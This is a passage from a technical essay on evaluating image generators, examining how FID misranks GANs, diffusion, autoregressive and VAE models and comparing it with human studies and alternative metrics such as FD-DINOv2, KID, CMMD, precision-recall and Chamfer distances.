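Not every network trained without labels is good enough. The Fréchet distance on features from SimCLRv2, one such network, has a correlation of 0.52 with the human error rate on ImageNet, which is worse than FID's. Heat maps of the kind Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made for FID suggest why the choice of network matters. In a picture of a bedroom, Inception-v3 responded mainly to a single object, while DINOv2 usually responded to the structure of the whole picture as well as to the important objects.

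Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because it agreed with their human data, so the same data cannot fully confirm the choice. The sample is also only eleven models, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet correlation of −0.76 is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.29.

### What the study says about likelihood-based models

The study's clearest result concerns diffusion models and GANs. Only three of the 41 models are purely likelihood-based, and for them FID largely matches human judgement. On CIFAR-10, the flow has an FID of 48.29 and an error rate of 8.8%, both the worst of the 13 models, while the VAE has 32.53 and 13.1%, close to the weakest GANs. On FFHQ, another VAE comes last on both measures, with an FID of 34.88 and an error rate of 8.8%. De Fauw and colleagues' raters had also preferred BigGAN to an autoregressive model with a much worse FID.

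FD-DINOv2 rates the FFHQ VAE too favourably. It gives that model 514 and StyleGAN2-ADA 515, although people misclassified 21.5% of images in StyleGAN2-ADA's test. FID is more accurate here because it ranks the VAE far behind. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) also found that the two measures it introduced did not correlate significantly with people's answers on FFHQ, although they correlated highly on the other three datasets. Replacing the feature network evidently does not solve the problem for faces.

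RQ-Transformer, an autoregressive model, is a more promising case for the claim that FID is unfair. Its FID is much worse than StyleGAN-XL's (9.71 against 2.91), but people had more trouble telling its images from real ones, with an error rate of 22.3% against 15.3%. The ranking by FD-DINOv2 is wrong in the same way (304 against 215). But RQ-Transformer is a hybrid, because its tokenizer was trained with a discriminator. The study therefore has no purely likelihood-based ImageNet model to test whether FID underrates that family on complex photographs.

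The human error rate can rise even as a generator's images become less varied. Strong guidance raised DiT's error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, the highest on ImageNet, while most of the variety within each class disappeared. FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24, but FD-DINOv2 only from 79 to 99. For anyone who needs varied images, FID is a better guide here than the human error rate. Stein and colleagues themselves say that FD-DINOv2 emphasizes fidelity more than diversity.

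All 41 models also date from 2023 or earlier, and none used training images from outside its own dataset. Newer models have much lower FIDs and may differ in ways the human evaluators never saw.

### Newer studies

In 2026, Yang and colleagues asked people to judge their FD-loss models. Voters saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, without knowing the source of either, and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. After removing invalid responses, the researchers had 2,929 votes from 17 people.

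In all three model families, voters preferred the version trained with FD-loss to the original. The researchers also compared three generators with real validation photographs. The most successful was pMF-H trained on three feature networks, with an FID of 0.77. The photographs have a worse FID, 1.68, but voters still preferred them, so FID ranked these two sets of images in the wrong order for realism. The vote does not measure the size of FID's error on other pairs, and 17 people is a small sample even if each casts many votes.

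A large difference in FID can be barely noticeable to people. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling*, Berman, Naiman and colleagues (2025) trained a one-step "student" to imitate EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes through its network. On FFHQ at 64 × 64 pixels, the student's FID was 6.54 and EDM's was 2.47. Thirty raters each compared ten pairs of collages of 36 faces and chose the more realistic collage in each pair. They chose the student's in 55% of the 300 comparisons.

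If every choice were an independent coin toss, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 8% of the time. The study therefore gives no good evidence that people prefer either model, and it doesn't show that FID was wrong. The student may have lost variety that is hard to see in 36 small faces, and the raters judged only ten collages per model. Stein and colleagues criticize tasks that ask people to judge sets of images, because one bad picture can decide the vote for the whole set. The same criticism applies to Yang and colleagues' grids.

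### Running a small check

A researcher who doubts an FID ranking can run a test like these in a few days. The real-or-fake task is a good choice if more generators may be added later, because it scores each one separately and the old tests don't need repeating. Stein and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes and earned roughly £2 each, so 25 participants cost about £50 per model before platform fees.

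With 25 people per model, the standard error on ImageNet was about 1.5 percentage points. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points between two models. The gap between BigGAN and ADM was 11 points, so 25 people per model would have been enough. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability takes about 100 people per model.

For just two generators, it is simpler to show people images from both side by side. If people prefer one generator 60% of the time, about 200 independent votes give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Detecting a 55% preference with the same reliability takes nearly 800. Votes from the same person or on the same images are not independent, so recruiting more people and using more images is better than asking a few people for many votes.

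The details matter as much as the numbers:

- Draw the images at random from the same sets that produced the FID scores, with the same mix of classes for every model.
- Show all images at the same size and in the same file format.
- Hide the names of the models and shuffle the order, including left and right.
- Give people practice with real photographs from the dataset, and tell them the right answers.
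- Fix the number of participants before looking at any results, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between people.

A human evaluation can show which model's individual pictures look more realistic to people. It cannot detect copied training images or a lack of variety, or predict how useful the pictures would be for training a classifier. If people prefer the model with the worse FID, the other model may still produce more varied pictures, which only a separate measure of diversity can rule out.

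## Restricting a comparison to models of the same kind

Human studies take time and money, so researchers often just compare FID only among similar models, meaning those whose training shifts FID in the same direction and by a similar amount. Suppose a perceptual loss lowers a model's FID by three points without a matching improvement in its images. If both models trained with that loss, the shift cancels out and the gap between their scores still reflects image quality, but if only one did, the gap is wrong by three points.

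This rule is useful because it does not require knowing the size of the shift, which is unknown for most kinds of training. But it only works if the shift is about the same for both models.

### How papers separate models

Researchers rarely give this reason for leaving out GANs or tokenizers trained with a discriminator. They mostly leave the practice unstated, and when they do explain a restriction, they usually give a different reason.

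The clearest explicit case is *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced R3GAN, a GAN that uses no pretrained network. Its tables list some rivals under a separate heading, "With ImageNet feature leakage". The paper cites Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to justify the separation, since many leading GANs have a pretrained ImageNet classifier in the discriminator.

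| Dataset | R3GAN, FID | StyleGAN-XL (listed separately), FID |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 1.52 |

R3GAN has the best FID in the main group on all four datasets, but StyleGAN-XL, which is listed separately, has a better FID on each of them. On FFHQ, two more of the separated models score better than R3GAN, so a single list would rank it fourth instead of first. Recall on CIFAR-10 gives some independent support for the separation, since R3GAN reaches 0.57 and StyleGAN-XL 0.47, even though StyleGAN-XL has the better FID.

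Huang and colleagues put GANs and diffusion models in the same main group and move a model out only if it uses pretrained features. They apply this criterion unevenly, because the main group on FFHQ includes LDM, a latent diffusion model whose autoencoder was trained with a perceptual loss that also relies on a pretrained classifier. LDM's FID is 4.98, so moving it would not change which model ranks first.

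Tokenizer papers often match the size of the code instead. *Flow to the Mode* (2025) groups tokenizers by bits per pixel. Its own tokenizer, FlowMo, has two versions, each built to match the bit rate of existing tokenizers. A third version, with continuous codes, was trained only for comparison with DiTo, the tokenizer from *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025). Equal bit rates make the comparison fairer, but the decoders may still have been trained with different losses.

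Another reason to restrict a comparison is that the models were tuned differently. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) lists GANs and VAEs in separate parts of its table because the GAN scores are the best from a large search, repeated for each dataset, while every VAE used one default setting throughout. The paper also reports Kernel Inception Distance, but only for VAEs and other autoencoders, because the GANs were not publicly available and retraining them all would have taken too much work.

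Tuning can matter as much as the kind of model. Lucic and colleagues, the source of the GAN scores, found that no GAN was best on every dataset, even with equal tuning. WGAN-GP had the worst FID of the seven GANs on MNIST and the best on CelebA. A GAN that usually did worse could beat a better one if researchers tried more settings for it. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the best FID for a fixed computing budget, not just the best score.

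*Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) also uses one generator architecture for all its models, so that the comparison isolates the learning criterion. Unlike leaving out a family of models, this approach still compares different kinds of training, but it removes the other differences between them. This makes the effect of the training method clearer, but it doesn't make FID any fairer to the methods being compared.

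### Reporting likelihood next to FID

Another approach is to use hybrid models, which can have both a likelihood and a good FID. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for five models trained on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same convolutional network. Some of the models add an invertible network that transforms the images, so the VAE no longer has to treat neighbouring pixels as independent given the latent code.

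| Training | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | about 7.0 | 31.4 |
| VAE | 4.4 | 171.0 |
| VAE with invertible network | 3.5 | 112.0 |
| VAE with discriminator | 4.4 | 58.6 |
| VAE with invertible network and discriminator | 3.9 | 28.0 |

To estimate the GAN's likelihood, they froze the trained generator, trained an encoder and a noise level to go with it, and computed a bound. The 7.0 is therefore approximate, and the GAN's true figure could be somewhat better.

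The two columns settle some comparisons that FID alone cannot. The last model beats the GAN on both measures, so a bias of FID towards adversarial training cannot explain its lead. It also beats the plain VAE on both. The last model and the VAE with only the invertible network each do better on one measure, so the table does not show which is better overall. This approach also requires likelihoods over pixels, which rules out most systems with a tokenizer.

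### Labelling the parts of a system

Family names are a poor guide to which models share a bias, and papers do not even agree on where diffusion models belong. A safer procedure is to label each system by its parts:

1. **Decoder loss:** the losses that trained whatever network outputs the pixels.
2. **Generator objective:** likelihood, noise removal, an adversarial loss or a mixture.
3. **Pretrained features:** every pretrained network that contributed to a loss, and whether it learned from ImageNet labels.
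4. **Guidance and selection:** the type and strength of guidance, and any filtering of samples.
5. **Sampling steps:** the number of passes through the network for each image.

Which labels have to agree depends on the question. A test of whether autoregression or diffusion makes better use of a tokenizer should keep the tokenizer fixed and let the generator objective differ. The decoder loss and the pretrained features should agree in almost every FID comparison, because they can shift the score without an equal change in the pictures. Guidance can differ if each model runs at its own best setting. Sampling steps can also differ if only the pictures matter, but not if the test is of what a model can do with a given amount of compute.

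Even models in the same narrow category can be trained with different losses. DiTo's decoder is a diffusion model, and its developers trained it both with and without a perceptual loss. For the version with the loss, they convert the network's output into an estimate of the clean image, compare that estimate with the original using LPIPS, and add the result to the training loss with a weight of 0.5. Both versions are "diffusion tokenizers", but the result of an rFID comparison with another tokenizer could depend on which version a paper used.

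Vashist and colleagues scored three well-known ImageNet systems that show what the labels add. They used each system's default sampling settings and a larger version of DINOv2 than Stein and colleagues did, so their FD-DINOv2 values are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| | StyleGAN-XL | LlamaGen-L | DiT-XL/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | GAN | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
| Decoder loss | No separate decoder | Not listed in the benchmark | Perceptual and adversarial |
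| Generator objective | Adversarial | Likelihood of codes | Noise removal |
| Pretrained features | ImageNet classifier in the discriminator | Depends on the tokenizer | Perceptual loss in the autoencoder |
| Guidance | Default | Default | Strength 1.5 |
| Sampling steps | 1 | 256 | 250 |
| FID | 2.09 | 4.13 | 1.92 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 318 | 270 | 109 |

DiT-XL/2 is classed as a diffusion model, but it generates latent codes for the autoencoder used in latent diffusion, so every pixel in its images comes from a decoder that was trained with a discriminator.

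If LlamaGen-L's decoder was trained with a discriminator and a perceptual loss, as VQGAN's was, LlamaGen-L is more like DiT-XL/2 than like HAM, the autoregressive model whose decoder generates one pixel at a time. Anyone citing LlamaGen-L's FID of 4.13 in an argument about likelihood training needs to check first how its tokenizer was trained.

The labels rule out FID comparisons between StyleGAN-XL and the other two, because only StyleGAN-XL has an ImageNet classifier in its discriminator. The scores suggest that this is right. FID puts StyleGAN-XL well ahead of LlamaGen-L, and FD-DINOv2 puts it behind. StyleGAN-XL also comes close to DiT-XL/2 on FID, although its FD-DINOv2 is nearly three times as high. LlamaGen-L and DiT-XL/2 may be comparable, depending on that missing decoder loss, and here both scores favour DiT-XL/2. (It also has about twice as many parameters, so the result says little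 about diffusion against autoregression.)

The number of sampling steps alone can change which model ranks higher. With 50 steps, DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 3.36, worse than StyleGAN-XL's 2.09. With 125 steps, DiT-XL/2 is practically level at 2.07, and with 250 it is better. A table that omits the number of steps could therefore show DiT-XL/2 as worse than, level with or better than StyleGAN-XL.

### Hybrids and losses that work both ways

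Hybrid models, which combine likelihood-based and adversarial training, are a difficulty for any rule based on kinds of model, and there are more of them every year. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took DeCo, a trained text-to-image diffusion model that outputs pixels directly, and continued its training with an adversarial loss added to the usual one. The discriminator used features from DINOv2. The architecture and sampling procedure stayed the same, so the result still looks like an ordinary diffusion model to its users. As a control, they trained another copy for just as long without the adversarial loss.

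With the adversarial loss, FID fell from 33.27 to 28.59 and recall rose from 0.361 to 0.406. The images also followed their prompts better. To check whether sharper detail alone could explain the gain, Lin and colleagues filtered the control's images until they had about as much fine detail as the adversarially trained model's. This lowered the control's FID only to 32.3.

Labeling models by component works better here than grouping them by family. The two copies differ only in the generator objective and the pretrained features, so comparing them measures the effect of adding that discriminator. Comparing the FID of 28.59 with that of a diffusion model without a discriminator should not be used as evidence of, say, a better architecture.

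The same experiments expose a weakness in the rule. When Lin and colleagues gave DeCo a perceptual loss instead of the discriminator, its FID got slightly worse, rising from 33.3 to 34.1, which they attribute to paler, flatter colours. A perceptual loss had greatly improved FID for the smallest pMF model. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the dataset and when the loss was introduced during training. Still, sharing a label evidently doesn't guarantee that two models' FID scores shift in the same direction, let alone by the same amount. Matching labels makes the shifts more likely to cancel, but I don't think it guarantees that they will in any single case.

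Some models are also hard to label. In AdvFD, the extra network that trains against the generator starts as a copy of Inception-v3. When Gao and colleagues started it from random weights instead, FID barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.85, but FDr6 rose from 3.92 to 5.69. Both versions also train with a fixed copy of Inception-v3 through FD-loss, so even the second should not be labeled free of Inception features.

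### When a restriction protects a weak model

Anyone who chooses which models belong in a comparison can also choose the winner. Shen and colleagues built a diffusion model for likelihood and compared its FID with that of models with similar likelihoods, namely i-DODE, MuLAN and DiffEnc. Their CIFAR-10 results include two other models that did not belong to this group:

| Model | Bits per dimension | FID | In the FID comparison |
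|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2.50 | 10.18 | Yes |
| MuLAN | 2.55 | 17.62 | Yes |
| i-DODE | 2.56 | 11.20 | Yes |
| DiffEnc | 2.62 | 11.20 | Yes |
| VDM | 2.65 | 7.60 | No |
| W-PCDM, weighted for likelihood | 2.35 | 6.23 | No |

The new model has the best FID within the group. Outside the group, VDM has a clearly better FID, and its likelihood is only 0.03 bits per dimension worse than DiffEnc's. W-PCDM, also outside the group, is better on both measures. On ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, the new model has the best likelihood by a wide margin, but its FID of 14.76 is worse than i-DODE's 10.31 and MuLAN's 13.19.

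Shen and colleagues put all the scores in the same table and say that they focus on likelihood and report FID for completeness. But a reader who saw only the sentence about similar models would overestimate the quality of the model's pictures.

Researchers can limit the damage by fixing the criterion for separating models before they see the scores. The criterion should refer to something that plausibly biases FID, such as a pretrained discriminator. They can also keep the separated models in the table, as Huang and colleagues do, so that readers can undo the separation. A rival model that scores better on both likelihood and FID, as W-PCDM does, should stay in the comparison, because a bias in FID cannot explain its better likelihood.

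Restricting comparisons also doesn't help people who have to choose between families of models. A company that needs fast image generation may be deciding between a GAN and a diffusion model, and the restriction gives it no way to choose. This is mostly a limitation of FID, and making no comparison is still better than acting on an unreliable one. The company can instead have people judge the images or use a measure that doesn't depend on Inception features.

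### Pairs of the same kind that FID misranks

A more serious problem is that FID can misrank models from the same family. Vashist and colleagues group their models by family, and each group below contains a pair that FID and FD-DINOv2 rank in opposite orders:

| Group | Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive and masked | RAR-XL | 1.19 | 263 |
| | VAR-d30 | 1.63 | 104 |
| Few-step | Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 |
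| | iMF-XL | 1.48 | 139 |
| Diffusion and flow matching | SiT-XL | 1.74 | 151 |
| | DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 109 |

The gaps in FID range from 0.18 to 0.44, well above what retraining or resampling would normally cause, and the gaps in FD-DINOv2 are far larger. SiT-XL and DiT-XL/2 even have the same number of parameters and use the same number of steps.

FD-DINOv2 is an imperfect measure, and a model with a better FID might simply produce more varied images, but that does not seem to explain the first two pairs. VAR-d30 has higher precision than RAR-XL (0.26 against 0.15) and higher recall (0.38 against 0.25), and iMF-XL leads Drifting-L in both. DiT-XL/2 has higher precision than SiT-XL and almost the same recall. However, precision and recall here also use DINOv2 features, so they are not independent of FD-DINOv2, and a human study of the same pairs would be more convincing.

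Such reversals can be counted across the whole benchmark, which has 23 models when each is taken at its largest number of steps and the four trained on a Fréchet distance are left out. FID and FD-DINOv2 rank 24 of the 71 pairs within a group in opposite order (34%), and 54 of the 179 pairs from different groups (30%). Three more pairs tie on FID. BigGAN lowers the second share because it is last on both scores. Without it, both shares are 34%.

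On this benchmark, restricting FID comparisons to models with the same family name does not make FID agree with FD-DINOv2 any more often. However, the pairs are not independent, and 10 of the 24 disagreements within groups involve one of the two Drifting models. One group is also defined by the number of steps rather than the kind of training. Most importantly, the benchmark does not list decoder losses or pretrained features, so the count is evidence against relying on family names but not against matching models on those components.

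FID and FD-DINOv2 agree more often when the models compared are much more closely matched. VAR, iMF and Drifting each come in several sizes, which gives ten pairs of models that share a design, and the two metrics rank all ten pairs the same way. They also agree on all nine pairs in which the same model, either DiT-XL/2 or the few-step model IMM, runs with different numbers of steps. These are easy cases, since a larger model or more steps usually gives better pictures.

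Even when tokenizers are closely matched, rFID does not reliably predict generation quality. Zheng and colleagues used DINOv2 encoders of three sizes and trained a decoder for each in the same way. From the smallest encoder to the largest, rFID was almost unchanged (0.52, 0.49 and 0.52), while the gFID of the complete systems rose from 3.83 to 4.81 to 6.77.

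## Comparing different kinds of model with other measures

Comparing only models of the same kind does not help someone choosing between a GAN and a diffusion model. FD-DINOv2 matched human judgments much better than FID on ImageNet and bedroom images. However, it changes only the features and still reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance. Other measures replace the formula, report fidelity and diversity as separate numbers, or add a statistical test.

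### Kernel distances: KID and CMMD

Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the Inception features but replaces the Fréchet formula with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a kernel, a function k that computes the similarity of two images from their features:

MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different real images, and y and y′ are two different generated ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three means are equal and the result is 0. The estimate is unbiased because it never compares an image with itself, so unlike FID, it does not rise on average when there are fewer images.

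KID's kernel is k(x, y) = (x·y/2,048 + 1)³. Because this is a cubic polynomial, KID compares only the averages of single features and of products of two or three features. Chen points out that KID is therefore 0 for any two distributions that agree on these averages. The earlier example with clusters at −1 and +1 contains such a case. The last column below instead uses a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), with a bandwidth σ of 0.5.

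| Model | Fréchet distance | MMD², KID's kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, the other missing | 1.82 | 4.06 | 0.48 |
| Both clusters, twice as wide | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| One broad Gaussian, no clusters | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

KID, like the Fréchet distance, ranks the model without clusters first, while the Gaussian kernel ranks the nearly correct model first. Chen's noise pictures scored better than real photographs on FID and marginally better on KID.

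Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses a Gaussian kernel on CLIP features and multiplies the result by 1,000. To test it, they made a worse version of Muse, a text-to-image model that fills in a tokenizer's codes over several rounds, by stopping it early. Raters saw pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and random seed, for 1,633 prompts.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
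| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID gave better scores to the version that people rejected. In another test, the researchers gave each code behind Muse's pictures a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. This obviously damaged the pictures, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. CMMD also gave stable values on small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images.

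These results are strong evidence against FID, but they don't show that CMMD compares different kinds of model fairly. The raters compared two settings of one model, and the researchers had already seen that FID gave better scores to every early-stopped version.

CMMD's bandwidth of 10 may also hide some differences between real and generated images. In the one-dimensional example, a bandwidth of 10 instead of 0.5 would again give the model without clusters a score of almost 0, because a wide kernel smooths over the clusters. CLIP features usually have length 1, so the features of any two images are at most 2 apart. If that applies here, CMMD is close to ten times the squared distance between the two average feature vectors, and it would hardly penalize a model that lost variety without shifting the average. Jayasumana and colleagues report, however, that the bandwidth had little effect on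 the trends they studied.

Gaussian kernels can fail on other data. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) found that these kernels ranked images from a different domain ahead of images from the same footage as the reference set.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

KID and CMMD, like FID, each give a single number, so a poor score does not show whether a model's images are unrealistic or lack variety. Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. The usual method draws a ball around every real image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

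Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, object that these scores fail to recognise two identical distributions as identical, react badly to outliers and depend on arbitrary settings. One odd generated image far from the rest gets a huge ball, which can contain many real images and inflate recall. They proposed two replacements that use only balls around real images:

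- **Density** counts how many real balls contain each generated image, divides by k and averages the results. It can exceed 1.
- **Coverage** is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

The choice of k still matters a great deal for three of the four scores. Vashist and colleagues computed them for 10,000 images from the one-step model iMF-XL, using Inception features:

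| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

At k = 1, 10,000 real photographs have a precision of only 0.51 and a recall of 0.52. A precision of 0.52 therefore matches that of real photographs at k = 1 but is poor at k = 10, so readers can't interpret these scores unless a paper reports k.

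Like the Fréchet distance, these measures give misleading scores for the two pentagons. With k = 1, the ball around each corner of the real pentagon has a radius of 1.18, so it includes the centre, which is 1 away. The generated point at the centre therefore lies inside all five balls, even though it is the generated point furthest from any real point. Precision, recall and coverage all equal 1, and density is 2.5.

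Something similar may happen with blurry images. *CADMA* (2026) computed precision on DINOv2 features for the nine face generators in the human study by Stein and colleagues. The VAE had the highest precision, 0.448, compared with 0.159 for StyleGAN2-ADA, yet people made the fewest errors when telling its faces from real ones. Precision can therefore overrate a likelihood-based model as badly as FID can overrate a GAN, perhaps because smooth, average-looking faces lie near many real faces in feature space, as the centre of the pentagon lies near all five corners.

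Precision and recall also have to be read together. When Chen increased the guidance of DiT-XL/2, precision was 0.89 at the strongest setting, but recall had fallen to 0.025. Density also has to be read with recall, since heavy truncation of StyleGAN2-ADA raised density from 0.96 to 1.94 but lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.22.

Coverage is often too high because one generated image can lie inside the balls around many real images and count for all of them. *CADMA* pairs each generated image with at most one real image and measures the share of real images that get a partner. It tested this score on two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs, gradually replacing one set's images from nine classes with images from the tenth. The new score differed from the expected value by 0.04 on average, and ordinary coverage by 0.24. But *Position* (2025) ran the existing measures of fidelity and diversity through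 a collection of simple checks and found that every measure failed many of the checks.

### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues avoid the balls altogether and measure distances directly:

Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from each generated image to the nearest real image

Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from each real image to the nearest generated image

Lower is better for both scores. A version with k neighbours averages the distances to the k nearest images. For the pentagons, Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.72 and Chamfer-Coverage is 0.66, so the scores reflect the difference between the two shapes. Each score is an average over individual images, so researchers can also find the generated images furthest from any photograph and the photographs the model has missed.

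To check the measure, the researchers altered sets of 50,000 real photographs and compared them with 10,000 others, using Inception features and k = 3:

| Set of real photographs | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no duplicates | 0.757 | 0.711 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
| 90% from a tenth of the classes | 0.768 | 0.740 | 11.23 | 11.14 |
| Only 100 of 1,000 classes | 0.752 | 0.362 | 11.15 | 12.99 |
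| Five copies each of 10,000 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 11.26 | 10.53 |

Chamfer-Fidelity hardly changes, which is correct because every image is a real photograph. Chamfer-Coverage worsens each time. Recall improves slightly when most images come from a tenth of the classes. It drops to exactly 0 for the duplicated set because every image's nearest neighbours are its own copies, so all the balls have zero radius.

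Their test with damaged images is less convincing. They added noise to the codes of 5,000 photographs in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decoded them. On DINOv2 features, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, while Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0. But the reference set contained the original of every photograph, so each damaged version had an unusually close neighbour, which a newly generated image would not have. When they repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, density fell from 1.13 to 0.93, a percentage change about as large as the rise in Chamfer-Fidelity.

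Chamfer-Fidelity also rewards copying. An exact copy of a reference photograph has a distance of 0, which is better than the distance for any new photograph.

The Chamfer scores could also overrate average-looking images. Suppose that real images have d independent features, each following a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If d is large, two real images are typically σ√(2d) apart, but a real image is only about σ√d from the average of them all. A useless generator that always produced that average could then beat real photographs on both Chamfer scores. Real features form clusters, which gives photographs closer neighbours and weakens the effect. Still, Vashist and colleagues tested no VAEs, so their results don't show how the measure scores these models, which precision overrated on faces.

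Both scores also depend on the number of images. The nearest image is closer when there are more to choose from, so Chamfer scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

### ZID and tests of significance

None of these measures indicates whether a difference could be due to chance. Chen's ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) does this with a permutation test:

1. Pool the real and generated images and compute the similarity of every pair.
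2. Add up the similarities among the real images, and separately those among the generated images.
3. Shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" at random, which gives the values that chance alone would produce.
4. Measure how far the two totals are from their chance values, once for their weighted sum and once for their difference.

ZID repeats this for three definitions of similarity and combines the resulting six numbers into one score, which a single large value can raise. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose score is at least as high as the score before shuffling.

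KID and CMMD do not measure the difference between the two totals. If a model produces too little variety, its images may resemble each other more than chance predicts, while the real images resemble each other less. Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* that MMD adds these two changes together, so they can cancel out. With 100 images and 100 features, KID detected 5% to 25% reductions in spread less than a quarter of the time.

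The noise pictures had a ZID score of 17.2 and held-out photographs 0.86, where higher means further from the reference set. ZID can also show whether a model's images have too much or too little spread. By this measure, DiT-XL/2 had too much spread in all six classes tested when run without guidance, and too little when run with strong guidance.

ZID has two drawbacks for comparing different kinds of model. First, its test rejected every BigGAN and diffusion sample in Chen's experiments at the lowest p-value the number of shuffles allowed, so it only confirms that today's generators are not perfect. Ranking them requires the ZID score, but every experiment with generators varied one setting of one model, so none used the score to compare different kinds of model. Second, ZID uses the same features as the other measures, so it doesn't remove the effect of leakage.

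*Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the difference between two models' KL divergences from the real data, provided both models have a likelihood. The unknown probability of the real data cancels out, so the difference can be estimated by averaging the difference in log-likelihood over test images. The method cannot include a GAN, and a better likelihood doesn't guarantee better samples.

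### Three comparisons where FID disagrees

The benchmark by Vashist and colleagues contains several pairs of models from different families that FID and the newer measures rank differently. All the scores below except FID use DINOv2 features and k = 1. The Chamfer scores are 100 times the distances between features scaled to length 1.

| Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
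|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| LlamaGen-L | 4.13 | 270 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| DiT-XL/2, 50 steps | 3.36 | 169 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 62.2 | 54.8 |
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.5 | 60.0 |

StyleGAN-XL has half the FID of LlamaGen-L, an autoregressive model, but does worse on the other five scores. Using unscaled features or three neighbours instead of one doesn't change which model does better on either Chamfer score. These results are consistent with the leakage expected from StyleGAN-XL's discriminator. A lack of variety cannot explain LlamaGen-L's worse FID, because LlamaGen-L has better recall and Chamfer-Coverage than StyleGAN-XL.

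StyleGAN-XL's FID advantage over DiT-XL/2 at 50 steps is even less credible. DiT-XL/2 leads by a wide margin on every other score, and in the human study by Stein and colleagues its human error rate was nearly twice StyleGAN-XL's. Stein and colleagues chose settings for the best FID, so they probably used more than 50 steps. Their result therefore supports the new scores but doesn't prove them right for the 50-step version.

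BigGAN and IMM, a generator that can work in one step, are harder to compare. IMM clearly covers more of the real data, with a recall of 0.38 against BigGAN's 0.06, but neither model is clearly more realistic. IMM is slightly ahead on Chamfer-Fidelity in the table, but BigGAN is slightly ahead when the features are unscaled (43.3 against 43.4, where lower is better), and it also has better precision. FID combines variety and realism in a single score, on which BigGAN leads by 1.4 points.

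These three pairs are part of a wider pattern. Eight of the benchmark's entries from other model families have a worse FID than StyleGAN-XL, but all eight have better Chamfer-Coverage and six have clearly better Chamfer-Fidelity. Of the other two, TiTok-L32 is practically level with StyleGAN-XL on fidelity, and one-step IMM is worse.

### Whether the new measures have their own bias

The five newer scores in the table could all be wrong in the same way, because they come from one DINOv2 network. *Rethinking Prediction Horizons* (2026), which scored the same saved images with several measures, warns that "correlated metrics are not independent replications".

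In the human study, people found images from the autoregressive RQ-Transformer harder to tell from real ones than StyleGAN-XL's, but FD-DINOv2 ranked StyleGAN-XL higher. Precision (0.504 versus 0.453) and the coverage score in *CADMA* (0.571 versus 0.410) are also higher for StyleGAN-XL. All three measures use DINOv2 features, so they may agree because they share an error.

Training can also make DINOv2-based scores misleading. Some generators now work directly on DINOv2 features, and others have a DINOv2 discriminator. A technique called REPA trains a diffusion model's internal features to match those of a pretrained network, usually DINOv2. The benchmark includes SiT-XL with and without it:

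| Model | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL | 1.74 | 151 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
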